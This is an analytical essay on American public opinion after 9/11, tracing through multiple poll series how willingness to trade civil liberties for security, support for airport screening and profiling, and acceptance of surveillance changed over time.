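In May 2019 the researchers recruited 1,250 Americans and had them read a typically alarming story about a recent terrorist attack. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read statistics comparing the risk of terrorism with other risks, such as cancer, car accidents and drowning in a bathtub. Three more groups read the statistics with an endorsement, which came from a Democratic member of Congress for one group, a Republican member for another and a senior military officer for the third.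 Everyone then rated the importance of various security concerns and foreign policy goals.

Peace Science Digest's *Facts Change Americans' Beliefs About the Actual Risks of Terrorism* reports that the share of people who treated terrorism as an important priority was 10 points lower among those who read the statistics without an endorsement. Republicans and Democrats both responded. Silverman and colleagues report that fear and the demand for action fell essentially to pre-9/11 levels and were still at those levels in a follow-up survey two weeks later. *Knowing is Half the Battle* (Krause, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) also concludes, from a series of experiments and observational studies, that education about terrorism reduces fear of it.

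Peace Science Digest says the effect was twice as large without an endorsement as with one. This is weak evidence that officials are poor messengers. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 250 members, and a 5-point difference between groups that small could easily be due to chance. Even the 10-point effect is only slightly larger than the margin of error for such a comparison.

The experiment contradicts the idea that people are determined to be afraid whatever anyone tells them, but it does not show that a president could calm the country. The participants read the figures once, with no opponent disputing them, and Peace Science Digest notes that the researchers thought lasting change would require a sustained shift in public discussion. Politicians have little reason to start one. Mueller cites the journalist James Fallows, who argues that an official who plays down the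 danger can never be proved right but will be blamed for any later attack. Spending and military success did not remove the fear, but leaders hardly ever tried explaining the odds, so the polls cannot show that explanation would have failed.

Timing also limits the result. By 2019, Americans had almost eighteen years of evidence that 9/11 was exceptional, but in October 2001 they had none, and US intelligence agencies expected a second, worse wave of attacks. Reassuring statistics could plausibly reduce the worry that lasted for years afterward, but nobody could have offered them with confidence when fear was first surging.

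## How fast did willingness to give up civil liberties fade?

How fast Americans became less willing to give up civil liberties depends on the survey question. On Gallup's trade-off question, willingness fell by 14 points between January and September 2002, then barely moved for three years. On Pew Research Center's question, it fell more slowly, then dropped sharply by 2009 before recovering. In the National Civil Liberties Survey, answers about specific powers mostly stayed the same. By comparison, most of the extra worry about terrorists harming one's own family disappeared within weeks of the attacks, while the expectation of another attack took until 2003 to settle.

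### Three series

The table shows Gallup's and Pew's questions alongside one that the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) introduced in 2011. AP-NORC asks people whether fighting terrorism sometimes requires the government to sacrifice rights and freedoms.

| Date | Gallup: take "all steps necessary", even if they violate basic liberties (%) | Pew: "necessary" for the average person to give up some liberties (%) | AP-NORC: "sometimes necessary" to sacrifice some rights (%) |
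|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | – | 32 (without "don't knows") | – |
| September 2001 | – | 55 | – |
| January 2002 | 47 | – | – |
| June 2002 | 40 | – | – |
| September 2002 | 33 | – | – |
| April 2003 | 33 | – | – |
| August 2003 | 29 | – | – |
| November 2003 | 31 | – | – |
| About 2003 | – | 44 | – |
| December 2005 | 31 | – | – |
| January 2007 | – | 40 | – |
| 2009 | – | 27 | – |
| July–August 2011 | 25 | 40 | 64 |
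| 2015 | 30 | – | 54 |
| August 2021 | – | – | 54 |
| March 2023 | – | – | 48 |

The Gallup figures up to 2005 come from Moore. The 25% figure for 2011 comes from Charisma News, and the 30% figure for 2015 comes from Gallup's *Americans Still Say Liberties Should Trump Anti-Terrorism*.

In the summer of 2011, three pollsters surveyed Americans within a few weeks of each other and found 25%, 40% and 64% willing to accept some loss of liberty to fight terrorism. Opinion can't have changed that much in that time, so most of the gap must come from the questions. Gallup counted people as willing only if they endorsed every necessary step, even steps that violated "basic" liberties. AP-NORC counted anyone who thought some sacrifice was sometimes justified.

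AP-NORC's respondents gave different answers when the question changed. In an Associated Press report on the 2011 poll, reposted by the blogger Dissent (2011), two-thirds accepted some loss of privacy and freedom, but a majority sided with civil liberties if forced to choose. In 2015, according to The Durango Herald, 54% said sacrifices were sometimes necessary. A broader question in the same poll offered a middle answer, and 42% put safety first, 27% put rights first and 31% rated them equally. That year, 65% chose liberties on Gallup's question. A reporter could have used the 2015 polls to write that Americans preferred liberty by two to one or safety by three to two.

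### Working out a half-life

Gallup's 2002 polls are the best evidence of how fast willingness to give up civil liberties faded, because Gallup asked the same question three times in just over seven months. Calculating the speed requires a floor for that willingness. The later polls suggest either 30%, the average of the seven readings from September 2002 to 2015, or 25%, the lowest of them.

With a floor of 30%, the calculation goes as follows:

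1. The excess in January was 47 − 30 = 17 points.
2. The excess in September was 33 − 30 = 3 points.
3. The excess therefore shrank by a factor of 17 ÷ 3, or about 5.7, which is what 2.5 halvings produce.
4. The two polls were 7.2 months apart, so each halving took 7.2 ÷ 2.5, or about 2.9 months.

With a floor of 25%, the excess fell from 22 points to 8, a factor of 2.75. That is about 1.5 halvings, which gives a half-life of about five months. The half-life is the time elapsed divided by log₂(first excess ÷ last excess).

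Sampling error makes both results much less precise. Carlson's *One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising* gives a margin of 3 points for the September poll, but that applies to all 1,003 respondents. Moore's table shows that only half were asked this question, so the margin on the 33% was about 4 points. The next table keeps January's figure at 47% and varies September's within that margin.

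| Assumed floor | If the true September figure was 29% | If it was 33% | If it was 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Already below the floor | 2.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 25% | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 8.3 months |

January's figure also had a margin of error of about 3 points. Combining the two errors raises the upper limits to about six months with the higher floor and nine months with the lower one. The higher floor gives no useful lower limit, because the excess could already have disappeared by September.

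The later polls support the shorter half-life estimates. For the first few years, a fall toward about 30% with a half-life of about three months fits better than a fall toward 25% with a half-life of five months. The slower fall would have put support at about 28% in April 2003 and 25% in December 2005, but Gallup found 33% and 31%, and the two readings in between were also higher than predicted. The dip to 25% in 2011 looks like a separate and much later change.

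Even this version doesn't fit the June poll well. Both curves put support at 35% or 36% in June 2002, but Gallup found 40%. Support fell 7 points in the five months before that poll and another 7 in less than two and a half months after it. Chance could explain some of the unevenness. Opinion may also have changed in steps, and a half-life, though a convenient summary, would then describe the decline poorly.

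The peak is unknown, because Gallup's series started only in January 2002. Extending the two curves back to 11 September gives 66% with the lower floor and 80% with the higher one, but no poll supports figures that high. The closest evidence comes from the National Civil Liberties Survey, whose interviews ended eleven days before Gallup's began. On its general question, 45% chose security, while the curves imply 52% to 54% for the middle of that survey. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is loose, but willingness may have been fairly level that autumn and started falling only in the new year.

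### Slower declines at Pew and AP-NORC

Pew asked its question before the attacks and again in the week they happened, while Gallup asked its own at neither time. In September 2001, 55% told Pew it would be necessary to give up some civil liberties and 35% said it would not. Majorities or pluralities still thought it necessary in each of the first three surveys after the attacks, according to Pew Research Center's *The 2004 Political Landscape*. In the fourth, half said it would not be necessary and 44% said it would. Pew's share took about two years to fall 11 points, while Gallup's fell 14 points in just over seven months.

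Later polls make it hard to name a floor for the share of Americans who saw a need to give up civil liberties for safety. *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (Heimlich, 2009) reports 40% in January 2007 and 27% in 2009. *Ten Years After 9/11* (Heimlich, 2011) reports that the share was back at 40% in 2011, with 54% disagreeing. The 2007 and 2011 readings alone would have suggested a stable floor.

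Davis, who compiled the polls from the 1990s, left out people with no opinion. On that basis, 32% thought sacrifices necessary in both March 1996 and April 1997. Treating the later polls the same way gives 61% in September 2001, 29% in 2009 and 43% in August 2011. Support was therefore 29 points above the 1990s baseline just after the attacks, slightly below it in 2009, and 11 points above it in August 2011.

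A failed attack may explain part of the rebound. On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. Pew Research Center's *Obama Image Unscathed By Terrorism Controversy* reports answers to a related question: whether people worry more that anti-terrorism policies protect the country too little or that they restrict liberties too much. In November 2009, 40% chose too little protection and 36% chose too much restriction. After the attempted bombing, the split was 58% to 27%. By a later poll in 2010, it had narrowed to 47% to 32%, according to Pew's *Balancing Act*. Pew asked the question about necessary sacrifices in 2009 and 2011 but apparently not just after the attempt, so the link to the rebound is only plausible. Reminders of 9/11 as the tenth anniversary approached could have had a similar effect.

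AP-NORC's series started too late to measure the initial decline, but it covers more recent years. AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021) reports that the share who thought sacrifices were sometimes necessary fell from 64% in 2011 to 54% in 2015 and was the same in 2021. Gallup's share moved in the opposite direction, rising by 5 points between 2011 and 2015. A change in method may have contributed to the fall in AP-NORC's series. AP-NORC (2011) interviewed 1,087 adults by telephone, whereas the polls in 2021 and 2023 combined online and telephone interviews with members of a standing panel, and people sometimes answer differently when no interviewer is listening. But method can't fully explain the fall between 2011 and 2021, because it was concentrated among Republicans.

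Older people were more willing to give up liberties in both series. In Gallup's September 2002 poll, 49% of people aged 65 and over accepted violations of basic liberties, and Carlson reports that every other age group was at least 15 points lower. In AP-NORC's 2021 poll, 61% of people aged 60 and over thought such sacrifices were sometimes necessary, compared with 51% of younger adults. Most of the older group in 2021 were in their forties and fifties in 2002, so people may have become more willing as they aged, but the Gallup and AP-NORC questions are too different to prove it.

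The latest reading in the three series appears to be from March 2023. AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023) describes support for such sacrifices as the lowest since 2011, with half the public saying they were not necessary. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, reports that 48% in the same poll said they were necessary. The 6-point drop from 54% in 2021 is only slightly larger than the margin of error for comparing the two polls, about 5 points.

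Since then, pollsters have asked about related subjects. Gallup's published results from August 2026 cover worry, confidence in the government and changes in people's lives, but not the trade-off. The Washington Examiner notes that pollsters repeated many of their 9/11 questions for years but have stopped. Verasight's *A slim majority put protecting democratic rights over fighting crime* is the closest to a current measure of the trade-off. In July 2025, 52% put democratic rights first and 48% put safety first. But the question was about crime, and people may weigh a familiar danger differently from a terrorist attack.

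### Had the government gone too far?

Gallup also asked whether the Bush administration had gone too far, been about right or not gone far enough in restricting civil liberties to fight terrorism. USA Today's *Government phone records reaction* lists the answers over four years.

| Date | Too far (%) | About right (%) | Not far enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | 11 | 60 | 25 |
| September 2002 | 15 | 55 | 26 |
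| August 2003 | 21 | 55 | 19 |
| November 2003 | 28 | 48 | 21 |
| January 2006 | 38 | 40 | 19 |
| May 2006 | 41 | 34 | 19 |

The share of respondents who answered "too far" nearly quadrupled. More than half of that increase came before the public learned of the NSA's warrantless surveillance in December 2005, so the disclosure cannot have started the increase. Most of the change came from the "about right" group, which shrank by 26 points, while the group that wanted more restrictions shrank by only 6.

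These answers kept changing after the answers to Gallup's trade-off question had settled. From September 2002 to around the start of 2006, the share accepting violations of basic liberties went from 33% to 31%, while the share saying "too far" rose from 15% to 38%. Americans were about as willing to accept violations in principle, but many more thought the administration had exceeded what they would accept. In the National Civil Liberties Survey, the share who expected the Patriot Act to reduce their civil liberties also rose, from 40% in 2003 to 46% in 2004.

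At first, people who noticed a loss of freedom tended to excuse it. Carlson reports that in September 2002, 30% said individual rights and freedoms had got worse since the attacks, and 57% of that group thought this had been necessary to combat terrorism. Only about 12% of all adults therefore saw a loss they considered unnecessary, close to the 15% who said in the same poll that the administration had gone too far.

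Even in May 2006, the 41% were a minority, while 53% said the administration had been about right or had not gone far enough. Judged by this question, tolerance of the government's actual policies outlasted willingness to accept "all steps necessary" by several years.

### Three waves of answers on specific powers

Davis and Silver asked about the same nine choices in each wave, so their survey allows a stricter test. The table shows the percentage who chose security, again with separate columns for re-interviewed and new respondents.

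| What respondents had to weigh against civil liberties | 2001–02, everyone | 2003, re-interviewed | 2003, new | 2004, re-interviewed | 2004, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security in general | 45 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 58 |
| Making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation | 72 | 75 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| Barring teachers from criticising anti-terrorism policy | 62 | 50 | 53 | 47 | 52 |
| A national identity card | 54 | 58 | 54 | 58 | 59 |
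| Indefinite detention of noncitizens | 49 | 43 | 43 | 39 | 38 |
| Monitoring telephone and e-mail conversations | 35 | 39 | 40 | 33 | 39 |
| Searches without a warrant | 25 | 23 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| Racial profiling | 18 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 15 |
| Investigating non-violent protesters | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

Only two specific measures lost much support. By 2004, support for indefinite detention had fallen by 10 or 11 points and support for silencing teachers by 10 to 15. Most of the drop for silencing teachers came before the second wave, while support for detention kept falling between the second and third. Support for each of the other six measures stayed within 5 points of its starting level. Among new respondents, average support for those six was 36% in the first wave and 37% in the last.

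In 2004, 65% of respondents chose civil liberties on most of the items, up from 61% in the first wave almost three years earlier. Davis calls the increase noticeable, but it is modest, and the items on detention and teachers account for it.

The oddest figure in the table is from 2004, when 58% of new respondents chose security in general, 13 points more than in the first wave. That gap is too large to be chance, yet the re-interviewed people had hardly changed, and the new respondents' answers on specific powers show no swing towards security. The 58% could be a misprint and is too doubtful to base any conclusion on.

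Many individuals again changed position even though the totals were stable. Davis sorted the re-interviewed people into five groups, from strongly for security to strongly for liberties, and compared their positions in the first two waves. About 41% stayed in the same group, 33% moved towards security and 26% moved towards liberties. Changing one or two answers was enough to move someone to a neighbouring group, so some of this movement was probably just inconsistent answering. People who started out strongly for liberties were the most likely to stay in their group, and two-thirds of them were still there in 2003.

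### Why did the series disagree?

Some of the willingness produced by the attacks may well have faded by mid-November 2001, when Davis and Silver began their survey, leaving a smaller decline to measure. But a late start doesn't explain why their results differ from Gallup's. Gallup took its first reading after Davis and Silver's first wave had ended, and its steep decline was over by September 2002, four months before their second wave began. If opinion on the nine items had changed in the same way between the two waves, Davis and Silver would have found it.

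Dropout can't explain the stability either. The people who stayed in the panel might have had firmer views than those who left, but new respondents' answers were within 4 points of the panel's on every item in 2003 and within 6 points on all eight specific measures in 2004. People willing to answer a long survey about terrorism, including the new respondents, may care more about it than most, but that would apply to every wave.

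Wording is a more likely explanation for why Gallup's share fell faster. Gallup's option was for the government to take "all steps necessary", with no stated limit, even if that violated "your" liberties. People might agree to that in an emergency and change their minds once the emergency seemed to be over. Pew asked whether the average person would have to give up "some" liberties, and someone who no longer trusted the government with unlimited powers could still think so. No pollster appears to have tested this explanation by putting both questions to random halves of the same samples throughout 2002.

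People may change their minds more readily about principles than about particular powers, but the survey's own general question is evidence against a simple version of this idea. That question was as abstract as Gallup's, yet the share choosing security was 5 points higher in 2003 than in the first wave.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people judge each power partly on its merits and that these judgements outlast the fear of an attack. Racial profiling was unpopular nine weeks after the attacks and stayed unpopular, while making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation was popular throughout. A person can hold either view without expecting another attack.

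How people responded to interviewers' objections in the first wave was a fair indication of which opinions would last. Both sides had wavered on detention, and support for it later fell by about a fifth. The majorities against profiling and for making membership a crime had looked secure, and both remained majorities.

Events also gave people new reasons to reconsider their views on indefinite detention and on teachers criticizing the government. In late 2001, indefinite detention was mostly still a possibility, but by 2004 the government had held some suspects for years without trial. Criticizing the government had felt disloyal in the first months after the attacks, but it became ordinary once the country was arguing about Iraq. The survey had no question about why people changed their minds, so these explanations are guesses.

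The third of Americans who still chose Gallup's security option seem to have applied that view to actual policy. In May 2006, after newspapers revealed that a federal agency was collecting telephone records, Gallup asked people who approved of the programme for their main reason. According to USA Today, 29% of all adults approved mainly because they considered investigating terrorism more important, even if it violated some Americans' liberties. Five months earlier, 31% had accepted such violations in principle.

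## Did support for airport screening and profiling fade as well?

Support for airport checks fell a little in the first eighteen months after the attacks and then stopped falling. In September 2001, 93% of Americans told Harris Interactive that they favoured "stronger document and physical security checks" for travellers. Corning and Singer report 89% in March 2002, 84% in February 2003, and between 81% and 84% in the next four polls, up to early 2006. MrWeb's *Continued Support for 'Homeland Security' Measures* (2004) also gives 84% for February 2004. By that month, support for monitoring mobile phones and e-mail, another measure in the poll, had fallen by a third.

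The wording probably raised these figures. Harris introduced the checks as a way of dealing with suspected terrorists, and the word "stronger" had no fixed meaning because the government kept tightening the rules between polls. In Ipsos' *September 11th Anniversary Study* (2008), 50% of respondents said airports had already done enough, 35% said not enough and 15% said too much. Many of Harris's 84% were probably endorsing the existing checks rather than asking for more.

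Most people did accept the existing checks. In August 2006, just after the discovery of a plot in Britain to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, 70% told Gallup that banning most liquids from cabins was an appropriate response. Gallup's *"Grin and Bear It" Is Motto for Most Air Travelers* also reports that 70% would not end any existing measure. Only a quarter said they would be annoyed by having to remove their shoes and belt, though 36% said so about being touched by a screener.

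More burdensome measures lost more support. In Gallup's *The Impact of the Attacks on America* (2001), 86% initially favoured making passengers check in two to three hours before a flight. Five weeks later, 75% did, according to Gallup's *Americans Want Tighter Airport Security at Any Cost*. The second time, Gallup asked about a rule lasting "at least several years", which may explain part of the drop. Support for a ban on all carry-on luggage fell from 51% in September 2001 to 41% in August 2006, even though the liquid explosives plot had just been uncovered.

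Harris also asked about using facial recognition to look for suspected terrorists in various places and at public events. Support fell from 86% in September 2001 to 80% in February 2004. Corning and Singer describe another Harris survey from September 2001, in which interviewers told respondents that facial scans at airports could work without a passenger's permission or knowledge and might confuse people who looked alike. Only 28% called such scans extremely or very valuable. About three-quarters gave an electronic fingerprint scan one of those ratings, but the interviewers had described it much more favourably. These answers came long before the TSA introduced face scans at checkpoints, so they are a poor guide to what travellers think now.

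### Body scanners and pat-downs in 2010

On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to blow up a Detroit-bound airliner with explosives hidden in his underwear. Within two weeks, 78% of regular air travellers approved of full-body scanners, according to Gallup's *In U.S., Air Travelers Take Body Scans in Stride*. In a poll by Ipsos (2010) a few days later, 74% of Americans supported "body scans or full body searches".

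By November 2010, the TSA was using the scanners more widely and had introduced a more intimate pat-down for passengers who refused a scan or whose scan needed a follow-up check. Screeners, who had previously touched sensitive areas only with the back of the hand, now used their palms and fingers, including on the groin and breasts. News reports described an uproar and calls for a boycott.

Polls that month gave very different results. Mataconis, in *Poll*, reported strong support for scanners in a CBS News survey. EPIC, a privacy group that had sued the government over the scanners, reported the opposite from a Zogby survey in *Majority of Americans Now Oppose Body Scanners and TSA Pat Downs* (2010). The table also includes results from ABC News/Washington Post's *Enhanced Scanners Win 2-1 Support, But Half Say Hands Off to Pat-Downs* (2010), YouGov's *Thanksgiving Travel and Full Body Scans*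 and Rasmussen Reports' *Most Flyers Okay With Full-Body Scans, Pat Downs*.

| Pollster | Subject of the question | In favour (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Full-body X-ray machines | 81 | 15 |
| ABC News/Washington Post | Scanners, after arguments for and against | 64 | 32 |
| YouGov | Full-body scans | 41 | 40 |
| Rasmussen Reports (voters who fly at least once a year) | Either a scan or a pat-down for some passengers | 75 | 18 |
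| Zogby | Scans and pat-downs | – | 61 |
| ABC News/Washington Post | The new pat-downs | 48 | 50 |
| YouGov | The new pat-downs | – | 70 |

The difference between Rasmussen's and Zogby's results may come partly from how their questions combined the two procedures. Someone who disliked only the pat-downs could approve of "either" procedure in Rasmussen's poll and oppose the pair in Zogby's. ABC News and the Washington Post found more opposition than earlier polls had. They suggested this might be because the controversy was growing and because they told respondents that the scanners produced images of a passenger's naked body. Seeing such an image seems to have made little difference. In YouGov's *Few Adults Support Enhanced Pat Downs* (2010), 55% said they were uncomfortable with a scan, and 60% of a different group said so a week later after seeing a sample image.

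People objected much more to the new pat-downs than to the scanners. YouGov found that 70% supported the traditional pat-down and 70% opposed the new one, so most people accepted being patted down, but not on intimate areas. *Most U.S. Air Travelers OK Sacrificing Privacy for Security* (Morales, 2010) similarly found that three-quarters of people who had flown at least twice in the past year would choose a scan over a pat-down.

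But few people turned against airport screening as a whole. In Morales's poll, 71% of frequent flyers said that any loss of privacy from the two procedures was worth it to prevent terrorism. In YouGov's poll, 67% of Americans accepted removing their shoes and 78% supported multiple identity checks. The share who thought screening was not tight enough did fall sharply, from 38%, apparently in January, to 14% in November, when nearly one in four thought it was too tight.

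### Support since 2010

AP-NORC polls show a clearer decline. *Americans Willing to Give Up Some Freedoms for Security* (Spak, 2011) reports that 58% favoured random full-body scans or pat-downs of airline passengers in 2011. AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) puts the share at 44%. The 14-point drop is well above the margin of error for comparing the two polls, which is about 5 points, although the switch from telephone interviews to a mostly online panel may have contributed. Over the same period, the share who thought it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights fell by 10 points. Airport searches therefore lost at least as much support as the general principle, whereas the checks in Harris's polls had hardly lost any between 2003 and 2006.

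Many people who disliked random body searches still wanted secure airports. Less than a month after AP-NORC's 2021 poll, CBS News' *Ways Americans want to fight terrorism today* (2021) found "wide approval" for increased airport security as a way to reduce terrorism. The wording of the questions probably explains the difference, since "increased security" does not specify what would happen to respondents.

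Americans also thought some screening procedures were more effective than others. In December 2021, 58% called body scanners very effective, but only 26% said the same of removing shoes, and 34% said removing shoes was not at all effective. The TSA ended the general shoe-removal rule in July 2025. People may tolerate a rule they consider useless, so the 2021 ratings do not show that the public had demanded the change.

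### Extra checks based on ethnicity or religion

Support for profiling travellers depended heavily on which practice a poll asked about. In the table, the figures on Arabs and Muslims come from Gallup, and those on passengers of Middle Eastern appearance come from Pew Research Center.

| Date | Who would face extra checks | Favour (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Arabs, including US citizens | 58 | 41 |
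| August 2002 | Passengers who appear to be of Middle Eastern descent | 59 | – |
| July 2005 | Arabs, including US citizens | 53 | 46 |
| January 2006 | Passengers who appear to be of Middle Eastern descent | 57 | – |
| July 2006 | Muslims, including US citizens | 41 | 57 |
| August 2006 | Arabs, including US citizens | 53 | 45 |
| December 2006 | Passengers who appear to be of Middle Eastern descent | 57 | – |

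Support for extra checks on Arabs fell by only 5 points in five years. That drop could be due to chance, because only half the sample answered the question in 2006. Each of those three polls came at most a few weeks after an attack or a foiled plot, so they could overstate support in quieter times. But Pew found nearly the same support in all three of its polls, which suggests that opinion was fairly steady.

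The July 2006 result is harder to interpret. Support for checks on Muslims was 12 points lower than support for checks on Arabs three weeks later, after the liquid explosives plot had become public. The plot could have raised support, or people could have been more reluctant to single out a religion than an ethnic group. The polls do not settle which explanation is right. Pew's identical results in January and December suggest that the plot had no lasting effect, but ABC News and the Washington Post found in November 2010 that people were equally reluctant to use religion and race in a passenger's security profile.

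After the failed Christmas Day bombing, support for profiling in general was high. Gallup's *Americans Back Profiling Air Travelers to Combat Terrorism* reports that 71% favoured more intensive checks on passengers who fitted "the profile of terrorists based on their age, ethnicity, or gender", and 27% opposed them. Support was 87% among people aged 65 or older and 56% among those aged 18 to 29.

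Ten months later, 70% told ABC News and the Washington Post that they supported using available information about passengers to decide who got extra screening. The pollsters then asked what a profile should include:

| Information about the passenger | Should include (%) | Should not include (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 86 | 12 |
| Travel history | 78 | 21 |
| Nationality | 55 | 43 |
| Personal appearance | 50 | 48 |
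| Race | 40 | 59 |
| Religion | 39 | 59 |
| Sex | 32 | 65 |

Many supporters of "profiling" evidently had behaviour and travel history in mind. In CBS News's poll that month, 37% thought ethnic profiling at airports was justified and 52% did not.

Support for openly ethnic or racial profiling has since fallen a long way. AP-NORC found 35% in favour at airports in 2011, and Tucker and Fingerhut (2021), in *Americans warier of US government surveillance*, report 15% in 2021. About seven in ten Black and Asian Americans and six in ten white Americans opposed it. The 20-point fall is larger than the drop in support for random searches, and probably too large to result from the change of survey method alone.

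### Why did 82% reject racial profiling?

In the National Civil Liberties Survey, 82% of respondents rejected racial profiling in late 2001 and early 2002. Around the same time, Gallup and Pew found that most people supported extra checks on Arab or Middle Eastern-looking passengers. The survey's question set out an explicit trade-off about police stops and detention, while Gallup and Pew asked about an extra airport check on one named group, without giving an opposing argument.

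In an ABC News poll from October 2001, 42% would let police stop and search at random anyone who appeared to be Arab or Muslim. The poll is included in *America and the War on Terrorism* (2008), a collection from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. That 42% is 24 points more than accepted racial profiling in the National Civil Liberties Survey, but 16 points fewer than accepted airport checks on Arabs in Gallup's September poll. Both of the less popular measures involved police, so the 24-point gap between them probably reflects the explicit trade-off and the naming of Arabs and Muslims. The 16-point gap may reflect the airport setting and the milder procedure. These explanations are rough because the polls also differed in other ways.

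In the same ABC News poll, support for police searches rose from 42% to 83% when the person fitted "the profile of a suspected terrorist". Yet 51% thought being Arab or Muslim should be part of that profile. Many people seem to have accepted ethnicity or religion as one clue among several, but not as the sole reason for a search.

Describing airport checks as unfair treatment of a group also reduced support for them. In September and October 2001, Zogby repeatedly asked about any policy that "singles out Arab Americans for special scrutiny at airport check-ins". Between 37% and 45% were in favour and between 50% and 57% were opposed, according to AEI's collection. Gallup had found 58% support in mid-September when it asked about "special, more intensive security checks" to prevent attacks.

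A change in the format of a poll question can look like a change of opinion. The Los Angeles Times article *Americans Still Divided on Issue of Rights vs. Security* reports a 2002 poll by the research group Public Agenda in which 58% preferred random screening and 11% wanted to screen only passengers of Middle Eastern origin. The newspaper called this a dramatic shift from the previous year. But someone could want both random screening for everyone and extra checks for some, and Pew found 59% in favour of such extra checks in August 2002.

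### Why did support for screening last?

Corning and Singer suggest that people accept security measures that seem to be a small burden or unlikely to affect them. They inferred this from which measures were popular and did not test it with an experiment. Other polls partly support the idea that burden matters. Banning all carry-on luggage was less popular than banning liquids, and the new pat-downs were less popular than scans. But in October 2001, three-quarters of Americans accepted arriving two or three hours early, a considerable burden. If burden determined support, frequent flyers should also have been much less supportive than everyone else. In the ABC News/Washington Post poll, 58% of people who flew at least once a year supported scanners, compared with 70% of those who flew less often or never. AP-NORC found no such difference on any subject in 2011.

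The polls offer less support for the idea that people accepted screening because it applied to everyone. Majorities also favoured extra checks for particular ethnic groups, so their support did not depend on equal treatment. Screening also did not affect everyone in practice, since 62% of Americans in Morales's poll had not flown in the past year.

People may have supported airport screening partly because they could see it. In October 2001, 68% told Gallup that visible measures such as National Guard troops at airports made them feel more secure. Less visible checks on travellers had weaker support. In a 2006 poll that Corning and Singer cite, just over half thought airport security officials should have access to passengers' personal data, such as credit card information and previous travel, while 43% disagreed. This fits the idea that people prefer checks they can see, but they may have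 considered the data more private than their luggage.

There is better evidence that people supported screening because it addressed the way terrorists had attacked. In mid-September 2001, 49% told Gallup that airport security deserved a great deal of blame for the attacks, while 22% said this of the CIA and 18% of the FBI. Later that month, 72% strongly favoured tight new restrictions on air travel in a Newsweek poll, but only 20% strongly favoured making it easier to monitor private communications. The liquids ban and body scanners also had support from at least 70% soon after plots that they might have stopped. The connection to recent attacks and plots explains why support was high at first better than it explains why support lasted. By November 2010, only 49% in YouGov's poll supported limiting liquids to 3 ounces, although Gallup had worded its earlier question about the ban differently.

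The idea that people grew used to screening is mostly conjecture. Morales found that more than two-thirds of frequent flyers who had gone through a scan or pat-down that year were not bothered by it, and that they were less likely to object than those who had not. She concluded that the prospect was more upsetting than the reality. But only about 180 people in her sample had been through a scan and 115 through a pat-down, and those who most disliked them may have avoided them. Her poll also compared different people at one time, so it cannot show whether anyone's attitude changed with experience. AP-NORC's figures are evidence against the idea, since support for random scans and pat-downs fell during a decade when travellers had plenty of time to get used to them.

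## Did support for surveillance fade, and what did leaks and new attacks do to it?

Support for government surveillance fell much faster than support for airport checks, but much of it later returned. By July 2006, Americans were almost as willing to let the government monitor phone calls and e-mail as they had been in September 2001, and more willing to accept street cameras. Leaks about secret programmes generally changed opinion less than new attacks did. The largest drop came between 2013 and 2021, when Americans came to oppose even the monitoring of foreigners abroad.

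### Harris's questions, 2001 to 2006

Between September 2001 and July 2006, Harris Interactive asked eight national samples about the same investigative powers in the same words. The table shows the percentage in favour of four of these powers, from the Harris release reproduced by LawFuel (2006). Two of the questions included a purpose, "to trace funding sources" for bank monitoring and "to intercept communications" for phones and e-mail. Corning and Singer suspect that these phrases helped justify the measures.

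| Date | Mobile phones and e-mail (%) | Bank and card transactions (%) | Internet forums (%) | Street cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | 54 | 81 | 63 | 63 |
| March 2002 | 44 | 72 | 55 | 58 |
| February 2003 | 44 | 67 | 54 | 61 |
| February 2004 | 36 | 64 | 50 | 61 |
| September 2004 | 39 | 67 | 59 | 60 |
| June 2005 | 37 | 62 | 57 | 59 |
| February 2006 | 44 | 66 | 60 | 67 |
| July 2006 | 52 | 61 | 62 | 70 |

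Support for monitoring phones and e-mail fell 10 points in the first six months and another 8 by February 2004. In the same six months, support fell 9 points for bank monitoring, 8 for forum monitoring and 5 for cameras. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, so chance could explain a change of about 4 points. That makes the drop for cameras borderline, but the other three six-month drops are almost certainly real.

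If support for phone and e-mail monitoring was falling toward a floor of 37%, the average of the three readings from February 2004 to June 2005, then the gap above that floor shrank from 17 points to 7 in about six months, a half-life of four to five months. At that rate, support would have been about 39% by February 2003, but Harris found 44%. The approach of the Iraq war, when two-thirds of Americans expected an attack at home, may have kept support higher. The later recovery is a bigger problem for the calculation, because it means support had not settled at 37%, even though it stayed around that level for sixteen months.

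Harris attributed the early decline to time passing and the fading of "the immediate horror felt on 9/11". The company's press release, reposted by McCullagh (2003) in *Americans nervous about Fed surveillance, want it anwyay*, also says nothing in the data suggested a negative reaction to the new powers. Another table in the release suggests otherwise. The share of people with little or no confidence that law enforcement would use its powers properly rose from 12% in September 2001 to 23% in March 2002, as support was falling. About three-quarters still had at least some confidence.

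Corning and Singer attribute the 2006 upturn in support to the London bombings of July 2005. That explanation fits the results for cameras, whose footage had helped police identify the bombers. Support for them rose 8 points between June 2005 and February 2006. But more than half of the recovery in support for monitoring phones and e-mail came between February and July 2006, long after the bombings. The plot to blow up airliners can't explain that later rise either, because Harris finished interviewing two weeks before news of the plot broke.

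Pew's polls do not confirm this recovery. The share who would let the government monitor "your personal telephone calls and e-mails" was 24% in January 2006 and 22% in December. When Pew left out the word "your", the share was 34% in December, almost exactly what Pew had found in August 2002. Either the rise in Harris's poll was temporary, or support rose only for monitoring suspects, whom Harris mentioned in its introduction and Pew did not.

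Of the four measures, only bank monitoring did not regain support. Its support fell 5 points between February and July 2006, and during that time newspapers revealed that the CIA and the Treasury Department were searching international banking records. The drop may be due to chance, and in a Los Angeles Times poll that July, 65% considered monitoring international transfers acceptable.
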